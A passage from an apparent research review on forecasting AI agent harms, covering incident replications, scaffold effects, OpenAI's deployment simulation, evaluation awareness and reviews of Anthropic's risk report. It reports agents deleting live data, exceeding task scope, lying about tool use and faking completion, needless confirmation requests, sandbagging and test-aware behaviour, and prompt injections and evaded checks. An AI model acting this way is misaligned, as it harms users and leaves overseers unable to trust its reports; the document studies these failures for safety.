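Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran each of five models three times in every version. With the hazard present, GPT-5.6-luna did harm in 18% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19%, GPT-5.6-sol in 25%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 31% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 33%. No model did harm in more than 1% of control sessions.

The 89% reproduction rate mentioned earlier is less informative about current models, because these five models reproduced 57 of the 108. Another 23 worked only with older or weaker models, and 16 only after changes such as giving the agent more turns or adding a product detail that the report had left out. The remaining 12 never worked, including the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised the planted request as an attack and refused it.

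The low rate in the controls is partly due to the experiment's design. Each control was meant to be an environment where even a reckless agent could not cause the harm, so removing the hazard was almost certain to remove the harm. The controls mainly show that the task alone does not produce the harm.

Even so, these experiments give some support to design-based forecasts. In the Replit rebuild, the records survived in all 15 control sessions, where the tests no longer touched the live database, whichever model was running. The sessions with the hazard support such forecasts less well, because between 67% and 82% of them ended without harm. For GPT-5.6-luna, predicting harm whenever the hazard was present would have been right 64 times and wrong 293 times.

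That model's average of 18% also covers a wide range of rates. Wang and colleagues ran 15 replications with it at least 30 times each. Four produced harm every time, including one with a cleanup script that reached the user's home directory. Five never did, including the Replit deletion (60 sessions) and a rebuild of Summer Yue's lost inbox (30 sessions). The other six produced harm in 40% to 93% of runs. All 15 had a real hazard, so knowing that one was present would not have been enough to predict which group a replication would fall into.

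The same hazard can also have very different results with different models. Across all five models, about half of the Replit rebuild sessions ended with the records wiped. GPT-5.6-luna never wiped them. In a smaller comparison, GPT-5.6-sol wiped them in none of three sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one of three. Most of the damage therefore seems to have come from Gemini and DeepSeek.

### Hazards that affect most models and hazards that don't

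Wang and colleagues attribute 75% of the variation in harm to differences between replications and only 2% to differences between models. This seems to contradict the prompt-injection tests described earlier, in which the choice of model mattered far more than the software around it. Splitting the results by cause removes most of the conflict:

| Cause of the harm | Replications | Lowest rate among the five models | Highest rate |
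|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious or altered tool or package | 13 | 49% | 73% |
| High-impact action that nobody checked | 19 | 29% | 44% |
| Action on the wrong database, file or account | 10 | 17% | 21% |
| Instruction planted in outside text | 43 | 0% | 28% |

For actions on the wrong target, the five models were almost equally harmful, so knowing which model was in use would have helped a forecaster little. However, each model had only about 30 sessions of this kind, too few to rule out moderate differences. The choice of model mattered much more for planted instructions. None of the 138 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 resulted in harm, while more than a quarter of those with DeepSeek did.

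Resistance to planted instructions also poorly predicts harm from other causes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a perfect record against injection but did harm in 26% of the sessions that involved no attacker. Most of the incidents with real damage also involved no attacker. A buyer who chose the model for its resistance to injection would still need to keep it away from the live database.

The 2% figure partly reflects which incidents were in the set. In 51 replications none of the five models did harm, and in 18 all of them did, so the choice of model could make little difference there. In the remaining 39, some models did harm and others didn't. With only three runs each, some of that disagreement must be chance.

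### Changing a warning, a rule or a check

The same method can test safeguards. Wang and colleagues took the replications that each model had repeated most often, where harm occurred in 85% to 98% of sessions, and changed one element at a time. In one test, they added a note after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests drop the live database. Harm fell to 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% of sessions for the other models. A note of the same length about something else left harm at 83% or more. Stating the fact without its consequence left it between 58% and 82%, and repeating the user's rule left it between 67% and 80%.

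These results suggest that many agents did harm because they did not connect their actions with what those actions would destroy. This explanation fits some models less well than others. In 22 of DeepSeek's 49 harmful sessions, a warning immediately before the harmful step made no real difference. Warnings also have a practical limit, since someone has to know about the hazard to write one.

Another experiment changed how a product checks tools that the user has already approved. It was based on an incident in which a tool's description changed after approval. Harm followed in 15 of 16 sessions when the product identified the tool by name, and in none of 16 when it compared the current description with the approved one at every call. Both versions could truthfully be described as asking the user to approve every tool, so a design-based forecast would need to include how the product checks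 tools after approval.

Checks on the form of an action were easy to get around. In one replication, a check blocked pages that a website's rules told automated programs not to visit. When the researchers moved the data to a page that the rules didn't list, GPT-5.6-luna fetched it in all three sessions. Across the five models, checks of this general kind allowed harm in 4% of sessions, but in 28% once the researchers adapted the situation to evade them. The two figures cover different sets of replications, so the size of the increase is approximate.

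Changing one line in a configuration file can also change what agents do. OpenAI's test agents had coordinated on a message board before they attacked an outside company in July 2026. Wang and colleagues recreated the message-board step with 70 agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, 35 of which lacked a key they needed. When the file listed a shared message board, 11 of those 35 posted requests for a key. When the same line listed a read-only site instead, none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running.

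### The advantage of hindsight

All of these experiments began with a hazard that had already been reported. Before July 2025, someone assessing Replit would have had to identify the shared database as a hazard among the product's other features. An experienced reviewer might well have objected to it, because programmers have long kept test data and live data apart. But Lemkin's complaint that the databases had to be separate and Masad's statement that the deletion should never have been possible both came after the deletion, so neither is evidence that anyone would have predicted it in June.

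The collection contains only reported incidents, so it also can't show how many false alarms a hazard review would raise. In a fairer experiment, reviewers would read the description of an unreleased product and list its hazards. Researchers would then build versions with and without each one. The average replication cost $3.28, so testing 1,000 listed hazards might cost about $3,300. But without an incident report for each hazard, it would be harder to judge whether the test was realistic.

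Hindsight is much less of a problem when developers use old hazards to assess a new model. Wang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 this way on 63 replications. It did harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models on the same set. The comparison leaves out the other 45 replications, 30 of them because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies. The risk that a new model will recognise a famous incident from its training data seems minor so far. Given the opening of each replication, three models identified the right incident in only 12 of 108 cases.

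### Past incidents as a guide to new products

A reviewer who has to find hazards in advance can look at what went wrong with similar products. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, built a tool for this. The user describes a product, and the tool ranks 2,034 past incidents by how relevant they seem. It compares the product with each incident on eight features, such as the type of technology, the field of use and the deployment setting, and also measures how similar the two descriptions are as text:

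score = σ(Σ_*i* *β_i* *m_i* + *β*_text × similarity + *b*)

Here *m_i* is 1 if the product and the incident match on feature *i* and 0 if they don't, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The weights *β* come from 50,000 pairs of products and incidents that OpenAI's GPT-4o rated for relevance. The type of technology has the largest weight (1.18), about twice that of the model class (0.63).

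For a digital wallet, the tool suggested an incident in which users of a chatbot service could see each other's private conversations. A search based only on text similarity suggested a dispute about an image generator's training data. GPT-4o preferred the tool's suggestion in 86.2% of 246 comparisons with the text search, and in 85.3% of 150 comparisons for products from a later period. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the tool was trained on GPT-4o's ratings and may just have learned GPT-4o's preferences. One of the researchers judged a sample of 50 pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them.

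Tang and colleagues also asked 21 people with experience of AI to plan a risk assessment for a product, use the tool, and then revise the plan. The participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 qualities in the questionnaire, including completeness and confidence. One participant started with bias, misinformation and job displacement, mostly from intuition, and adjusted the scores after reading about real cases.

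The study had no control group, and nobody other than the participants rated the plans. People who spend up to two hours thinking about a product's risks might improve their plans without any tool, or just feel that they had. The study also did not check whether the hazards participants identified later caused harm. To find out, researchers could give incident records to half of a group of reviewers, seal all the reviewers' lists of hazards, and compare the lists with what happened after release.

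The tool's eight features may also be too coarse for a hazard like Replit's, because none of them records whether a product keeps test and live data apart. A reviewer of another coding service might see the Replit deletion in the results because the two products are similar, but would still have to ask how that service stores its data.

### The same model inside different software

Most published safety tests send questions straight to a model. In a product, other software controls what the model reads and what happens to its answer. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much this software, called a *scaffold*, changes test results. The study put up to 2,617 questions to each of six models, both directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. The questions came from published tests of social bias, truthfulness, *sycophancy* (agreeing with whatever the user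 seems to believe) and whether a model refuses the right requests.

In the first scaffold, called ReAct, the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools such as a calculator. In the second, another copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first copy may revise it. In the third, called map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, answers each separately and combines the results.

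On average, 75.9% of direct answers counted as safe, compared with 75.1% for ReAct, 75.0% with a critic and 68.6% for map-reduce. Map-reduce therefore gave about one more unsafe answer per 14 questions than direct answering did.

Part of this drop occurred because three of the four tests are multiple choice, and map-reduce usually lost the answer options when it split up a question. In a sample of 150 questions split into 423 parts, half the questions included options, but only 8 of the parts did. When Gringras restored the options in a smaller experiment on bias and truthfulness, four models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, while Llama 4 recovered nothing.

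The answer format changes the results even without a scaffold. Gringras put matched questions to five models in multiple-choice and open-ended form. When the models answered in their own words, the share of safe answers rose from 94.3% to 99.2% on the bias test and from 33.7% to 53.3% on the sycophancy test. Their score on a general knowledge test fell from 85.4% to 76.2%. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so these gaps may come partly from the scoring.

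Averages also hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce changed the average by only 0.4 percentage points, but Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 49.0% to 32.2% and Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. A company that tested the two models directly would see a gap of 38 points, which would shrink to 2.4 points if it then used map-reduce.

Knowing the type of scaffold is not enough to predict its effect. On 50 bias questions with DeepSeek V3.2, Gringras's map-reduce lost 28 points, while a version from the software library LangChain lost four. In LangChain's version, each part of the process also received the original question.

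The wording of internal instructions can also affect accuracy. In another experiment, every scaffold made the same four calls to the model, and only the instructions changed. A strong instruction to look for bias reduced accuracy on the bias test from 88.7% to 66.7% for Mistral Large 2, but only from 96.3% to 94.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the loss came on questions where the passage contained the answer but the models more often replied that they couldn't tell. Someone reading a specification that lists "a review for bias" as a safeguard would not learn from it that the review could reduce accuracy, or by how much.

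The tests measured answers to questions rather than actions, and the scaffolds were much simpler than commercial products. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, also built most of the test software. Without that model's results, the average loss caused by map-reduce is 5.6 points instead of 7.3, so the main result does not depend on including it.

Wang and colleagues found little effect when they moved two models from their own software into commercial coding products. GPT-5.6-sol did harm in 3 of 30 sessions in the researchers' software and 3 of 30 in OpenAI's product. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did harm in 4 of 30 sessions in the researchers' software and 3 of 30 in Anthropic's product. But nearly all of this harm came from one of the ten incidents tested, so the comparison had little chance of revealing a difference.

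### From the bare model to the product

Testing a model alone can miss a harm that depends on what the product does with the model's output. In four of the prompt-injection attacks that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, the product automatically displayed an image in the agent's reply, and loading the image sent private data to the attacker. In a test of the model alone, the same reply would be a few words and a strange web address, which someone might notice, but no data would leave the system.

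The surrounding software can also make a product safer than its model. A test of the model alone would not measure the protection from Replit's separate databases or the risk from the shared database it used in 2025.

A developer can still use bare-model tests to narrow down the choice of model, but needs to test the finished product with its real prompts, tools and settings, and to repeat those tests when the software changes, even if the model stays the same. Replications like those of Wang and colleagues can be inexpensive. Running the whole set on one model cost between $0.54 and $47, depending on the model, although connecting the tests to a commercial product would take additional work.

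## Tests of behaviour and how well they forecast conduct after release

Even a test of the finished product can mislead if its tasks are unlike those that users bring. To measure how much, researchers have to forecast a model's behaviour before seeing it in use, then compare the forecast with what the model does. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, made this comparison at OpenAI for several versions of GPT-5. Their data also show how well some of the company's usual tests would have predicted the models' behaviour.

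### Written scenarios and difficult prompts

Testers write many safety tests by hand. For example, they give a model an impossible coding task and see whether it cheats. These tests can cover situations that are rare or too dangerous to wait for. But the testers choose how often each situation appears, so a model that cheats in 30% of the tests might cheat in 3% of real coding sessions or in almost none.

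Other tests reuse real requests. OpenAI tests new models on Challenging Prompts, a collection of user prompts that caused earlier models to misbehave, and publishes the results. These prompts are realistic but not typical. GPT-5.1 produced harassing content in 29.4% of the relevant tests but in 0.07% of answers in ordinary use, a rate about 400 times lower.

A forecaster can try to convert one rate into the other. For each kind of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues fitted a line to the results of three earlier models:

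log *q* = *α* log *x* + *β*

Here *x* is the share of unsafe answers to the difficult prompts, and *q* is the rate in ordinary use. Three models are very few for estimating two unknowns. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the difficult prompts about non-violent crime, so the line predicted 0.7 such answers per 100,000 in use. The observed rate was 11.4, not much lower than the previous model's 13.2. OpenAI may have fixed the failures found by its difficult prompts without doing much about the others.

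### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term *evaluation gap* for the difference between a model's performance in pre-release tests and in the real world. Part of the gap comes from tests that measure the wrong thing. In a multiple-choice test, for example, a model can often find the right option by a shortcut, so its score overstates its ability. A score can also understate ability, because models sometimes do worse in tests than elsewhere, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

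Two models with similar benchmark scores can also behave differently in use. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models fine-tuned to sound warm or empathetic. These models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. OpenAI had a comparable problem in 2025 with an update to GPT-4o that flattered its users.

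Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model, also does not fully predict how the model will behave after release. Bengio and colleagues note that the results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds they get and which tools the model can use. If one team finds nothing, a different team might still find problems.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

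None of this shows how large the gap is. Measuring it requires counting the same behaviour in the same way before and after release, which is what Williams and colleagues' method, *deployment simulation*, is designed to do. It has five steps:

1. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove details that identify the user, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
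2. The new model writes the next answer.
3. An automated audit searches these answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. A language model grades the answers for each known kind of misbehaviour, following instructions that the researchers then freeze. The share of answers with a given fault is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader goes through real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

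Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 for train times, got an answer and then asked about ticket prices. The researchers would delete GPT-5.2's answer about prices and everything after it, and have GPT-5.4 answer instead. The test situations come from real users, in roughly the proportions to expect after release, so the researchers don't have to guess which ones will arise.

In the sum for expected harm given earlier, the old conversations supply the frequency of each situation, and the new answers supply the chance of a harmful act. The size of the loss is missing, because the grader only labels answers and nobody checks whether a user came to harm. An accurate forecast would therefore predict misconduct rather than harm. If the grader made the same error before and after release, the comparison would not reveal it.

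Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations held with four models between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and the rest were split evenly among GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files, so most of the results describe ordinary chat.

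They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, such as hate, help with crimes or encouraging a user's delusions. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's result or claiming to have finished a task.

### Predicting whether a problem will grow

The simplest use of a forecast is predicting whether a fault will become more or less common with the new model. Williams and colleagues could compare the simulation with the difficult prompts for nine kinds of content across three releases, or 27 cases. In 13 of these, the rate in use changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13 (92%) and the difficult prompts in seven (54%). Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

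There are only thirteen cases, and three of them concern extremist content. The difficult prompts drew no unsafe answers on that subject from any of the models, so they could not indicate a direction. The simulation got all three right, but based on only a handful of answers. Excluding these cases, the simulation got nine out of ten right and the difficult prompts seven, so the simulation still did better, but by a much smaller margin.

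Difficult prompts also exist only for some kinds of misbehaviour. The simulation can use the same sample of conversations for every kind, so each new one requires only a grader. Across all 20 kinds, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 84% of the cases where it changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

### How close the forecast rates were

Williams and colleagues also compared forecast and observed rates for 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rates.

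A high correlation is easy to get here, because some faults are more than 100 times as common as others and stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation's correlation is about 0.88, calculated from the published rates. Assuming that every rate stayed the same as for GPT-5.2 gives 0.87.

The simulation did no better than that assumption in the main statistical test either. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast *p* by how surprising it made the outcome, where *K* of *N* real answers had the fault:

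score = −[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

Lower scores are better. The simulation had the lower score for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average was slightly worse (p = 0.66). If neither method were better, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three.

Some of the individual forecasts were far apart from the previous model's rates, in both useful and misleading ways. All the figures below are per 100,000 answers:

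| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation forecast lying about tools very accurately. OpenAI could have learned from it that the rate was about to triple, which the previous rate could not have shown. The simulation also predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would halve, but it rose. These two behaviours and calculator hacking account for nearly all of the difference in average score between the simulation and the previous rates. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the better average score.

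The simulation predicted the rate after release better than the previous rate did for 8 of the 11 faults whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and for 3 of the 9 that changed less. This makes it useful for spotting changes, but before release nobody knows which faults will change that much. A developer could sensibly investigate when the simulation forecasts a large change, and put less trust in a forecast of a small one.

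The GPT-5.4 forecasts were also not made entirely in advance. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, the day before they looked at the outcomes. The published results use the second set, with two errors in the comparison figures corrected. After the corrections, the second set predicted better than the difficult prompts did (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues do not count this as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The first set did not clearly predict better than the difficult prompts (p = 0.13).

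### Calculator hacking

In *calculator hacking*, a model uses its web browser to do a calculation while behaving as though it had searched for something. The answer may well be right, but the user gets a false impression of where it came from. This behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1.

For GPT-5.4, OpenAI's simulation produced a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 answers, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast was a sixfold fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate rose threefold. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been much closer. Chance can't explain the error, because the simulation found about three cases in some 200,000 answers, and the later rate would have produced about 70.

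The cause could be that people asked GPT-5.4 different things, or that the model behaved differently in the simulation than in the product. Williams and colleagues separated these by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Writing *r*(5.4 → 5.2) for the rate when GPT-5.4 answers GPT-5.2's old conversations, the total error is the product of two ratios:

*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4 → 5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4)]

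The first ratio on the right measures the effect of using old conversations, because both of its rates come from the same model and simulation. The second ratio compares the simulation with the real product on the same kind of conversation. If the simulation had matched the product exactly, the largest error for any fault would have been about 2.5-fold. The mismatch between simulation and product must therefore account for a factor of at least eight in the error for calculator hacking.

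This is fairly encouraging for the method, since engineers can improve a simulation but can't know what users will ask next month. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main problem was software that generated the simulated answers differently from ChatGPT. They later fixed it but had not yet shown that the fix would have corrected this forecast.

Calculator hacking is also the only test of whether the audit in step 3 can find a new fault. Williams and colleagues ran the audit on simulated GPT-5.1 answers, and it would have revealed the habit before release. But they already knew about the habit, and it was fairly common.

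An audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would detect anything that occurred at least ten times. A fault that affects one answer in 35,000 should occur about 20 times in that sample, and the chance of fewer than ten is only 0.5%. They allowed for up to ten unknown faults, which brings the total risk of missing one to 5%. The result therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, new faults more common than about one answer in 35,000. At a million answers a day, a fault just below that limit would still occur about 28 times daily.

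### Evaluation awareness

Models may behave better when they recognise a test. Williams and colleagues measured how often GPT-5.2 could recognise tests, comparing real conversations with a set of published and private tests. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or real use. Other monitors checked the model's reasoning for remarks that it was being evaluated, and for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how it will be overseen or graded.

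| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real conversations | Alignment tests |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classifies the transcript as a test | 5.4% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Model mentions in its reasoning that it is being evaluated | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 62% to 76% |

The separate copy also recognised at least 98.9% of transcripts from every other group of traditional tests, including mathematics and coding. It mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Some of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

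The first figure shows that a model can find the clues when it looks for them, not that GPT-5.2 was looking for them as it worked. The figures for GPT-5.2's own reasoning are better evidence of that, but they would miss a model that looked for the clues and kept this out of its written reasoning.

In the worst case, a model would behave well whenever it suspected a test and badly otherwise. If it recognised tests as well as GPT-5.2 does, it would pass nearly every traditional test and misbehave in about 95% of real conversations. Nobody has shown that GPT-5.2 behaves this way, but passing a recognisable test can't rule it out, however many times testers repeat the test. The rule of three doesn't help, because it applies only if the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use.

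In simulated conversations, all three signs of awareness appeared at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, which is a major advantage over written scenarios. But the comparison used GPT-5.2's own old conversations, so it doesn't show whether a new model would notice that the earlier answers were in another model's style.

### Simulating tools for agents

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model is an agent. A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in a session, and each result depends on files and servers that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model work on the live systems would risk causing the damage the test is meant to predict.

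Williams and colleagues had another language model invent the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used Codex. To make the responses realistic, they gave the simulating model four kinds of help:

- the record of the original session, so that a repeated command could return the same result, including any temporary failure
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
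- a database of past tool calls and the responses to them
- read-only access to network services

They then showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 one real and one simulated ending to the same session and asked which was real. Without the extra help, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing.

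This result shows that one judge could not tell the two apart. GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools, so the judge may have shared its blind spots. Realistic responses also don't guarantee accurate forecasts. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, it misbehaved at rates similar to the real ones, which is encouraging. Williams and colleagues also forecast rates for the next model, GPT-5.5, but did not report whether those forecasts were accurate.

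Simulated tools are suited to testing for hazards already present in the old sessions. For example, if a test suite in the copied code was connected to a live database, as in the reconstructed Replit incident, a replay might show the new model running the tests. But the model simulating the tools would have to infer that the tests could destroy real records, and report their loss.

### Rare failures and new access

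A replay can reveal only failures that happen in the conversations it uses so, like other tests, it will usually miss very rare ones. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the imbalance, which is similar to the methods for rare failures described earlier.

That remedy doesn't work for new access, such as permission for ChatGPT to send email, because the old conversations contain no requests that relied on it. Williams and colleagues state that their results are not evidence that their forecasts would hold up under such step changes. Their successful forecasts all involve one chat product whose models changed while its uses stayed broadly similar. For a new permission, a forecaster has to check the specification for what has become possible, then write scenarios by hand.

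Use also varies even when access stays the same. The typical fault's rate varied more from week to week with a single model than from one model to the next, although changes to ChatGPT's instructions may have caused some of this variation. A forecast that is right for the third week after release may therefore be wrong by the tenth.

The method also favours developers over outsiders, who don't have the private conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The WildChat simulation correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for a coin toss. An outside researcher could use it to look for large problems, but not to check a developer's figures closely. It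 is also untested on other companies' models, and it may suit OpenAI's models best because the conversations come from ChatGPT.

### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

When developers decide whether to release a model, they usually have no forecasts that anyone has checked. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

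In September 2026 OpenAI went further and cancelled a release. It had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and Codex in October to carry out more complex tasks with less human help (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*). Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", explaining that it was too deceptive and went beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within the authorised scope of a task and one on reporting its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

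The decision therefore rested on tests of propensity. OpenAI had described the model as state of the art in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity, so the problem was not a lack of ability. A list of the product's tools and permissions would not have revealed the problem.

Comparing two models on the same test partly avoids the problem of converting test results into real rates. If the test exaggerates both models' faults equally, the worse model still looks worse. But the comparisons on difficult prompts also used the same test for both models, and they got the direction of the difference right in only 7 of 13 cases. Those tests covered forbidden content rather than deception, so they are only a loose guide to how far OpenAI could trust its result.

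A model that recognises a test has more reason to behave well, so evaluation awareness is less of a worry when a model fails a test than when it passes. An artificial scenario might still provoke conduct that real users would rarely see. Nobody can check whether this happened with GPT-6.1 Astra, because it remains unreleased and has no record in public use. The warning may have correctly predicted harm that OpenAI prevented by withholding the model, or it may have been a false alarm that kept a product off the market.

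### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concerns a much rarer kind of harm. One part estimates the risk that misaligned models could cause a catastrophe in high-stakes settings. It rates the risk "low", up from "very low" in the previous report, according to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

No company can estimate such a risk by counting catastrophes, so Anthropic argues for its rating with a series of claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they could do little harm unnoticed. Another is that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped detection. Anthropic bases this second claim on experience with its earlier models, experiments with training meant to produce bad behaviour, the training of the current models, and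 tests of their alignment.

The argument from training is close to a design-based forecast, since it is based on how the model was made. The other grounds are based mainly on observation. Anthropic considers severe misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each of the four grounds, and "very unlikely" overall. Combining the grounds this way is reasonable if they can fail separately. But a model that recognised tests could undermine both the alignment tests and the good record of earlier models, if that record also depends on tests. Anthropic lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its assessment.

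In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

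Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged Anthropic's argument and the evidence it chose to present, without testing the models again. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing and the conclusions stayed the same.

OpenAI held back a capable model because of how it tended to behave, while METR accepted a low rating because Anthropic's models still lacked certain capabilities. METR's reason is in some ways safer, because it doesn't require knowing what a model would do when it believes nobody is watching. But it still depends on capability tests, and sandbagging can make a model look weaker than it is.

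*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has just taught its models to game the alignment benchmarks. If it has, a better score after training might reflect familiarity with the test. Cotra adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control.

Later events are unlikely to settle whether Anthropic's rating was right, because a year without a catastrophe is about equally likely whether the risk is "low" or "very low". If a forecast of calculator hacking is 21 times too low, someone will notice within weeks, but an error of that size in an estimate of catastrophic risk could go unnoticed until the catastrophe happens.

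An argument that relies on models' limited capability also stops holding as models improve. METR later had much wider access to Anthropic's data for another part of the report, on the risk that models could automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

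## Incidents with tool-using agents: which forecasts came true

METR accepted Anthropic's low rating mainly because the models could not yet do much harm. The same limit explains why little harm followed the first warnings about AI agents in the spring of 2023.

### Auto-GPT and the forecasts of 2023

The warnings concerned Auto-GPT, a free program by the game designer Toran Bruce Richards that turned OpenAI's GPT-4 into an agent. A user gave it a broad goal, such as researching a market. The program then had the model list tasks, carry them out with tools such as a web browser, save the results and write new tasks. In "continuous mode" it ran without stopping for approval, and its documentation warned that it might then do things the user would not normally authorise.

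Auto-GPT's access and autonomy gave reason to worry. On 18 April 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* called such agents "a step towards dangerous deployment of autonomous AI" because they limit human oversight. It also described an early trial in which someone told a version named ChaosGPT to destroy humanity. ChaosGPT ran a few Google searches and tweeted about an old Soviet nuclear bomb. The Center thought it lacked both the intelligence and the means to do anything worse.

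Other early users had similar experiences. In *On AutoGPT*, a post from the same month, Mowshowitz looked for things the program had achieved and found little beyond some market research. AutoGPT strayed from its tasks, got stuck in loops and left work half finished. Mowshowitz called it harmless for now and correctly predicted that there would be no string of major incidents in the short term.

He also predicted that by the end of 2023 people would have released agents onto the internet that no one could control or shut down. No such agent is known to have existed by then. Auto-GPT's design gave a reason to doubt the prediction. The program had to send each step to OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could have stopped any copy by cancelling its access. This reasoning would not apply to an agent running on a model that its owner had downloaded.

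In Metaculus' *When will an agentized-LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported to have* (2023), 43 people on a public forecasting site estimated when someone would first report significant real-world harm from such a system. In May and June 2023, their median date was 5 May 2024, and they put a 75% chance on a report before 13 January 2025. Metaculus lists the question as unresolved, with a deadline of January 2027. The Replit deletion, an early candidate, came six months after the January 2025 date. The forecasters were probably too early, but they had left a 25% chance of a later date, so they were much less wrong than a flat prediction of harm by May 2024 would have been.

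Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) covered break-ins to other computer systems before 2025, and the answer was no.

Auto-GPT's description would need few changes to fit a current agent, which also plans its own tasks, browses the web and can run without approval. The main difference is that current models can keep to a long plan and recover from mistakes. Replit's agent could build a working application within hours, and the same model could also destroy the application's data. A forecast based only on access and autonomy would have predicted much the same harms in 2023 as in 2026, and it was wrong in 2023 because it left out capability. An argument that an agent is harmless because its model is weak, like METR's argument about Anthropic's models, no longer holds once the agent runs on a more capable model.

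### Why the lethal trifecta follows from design

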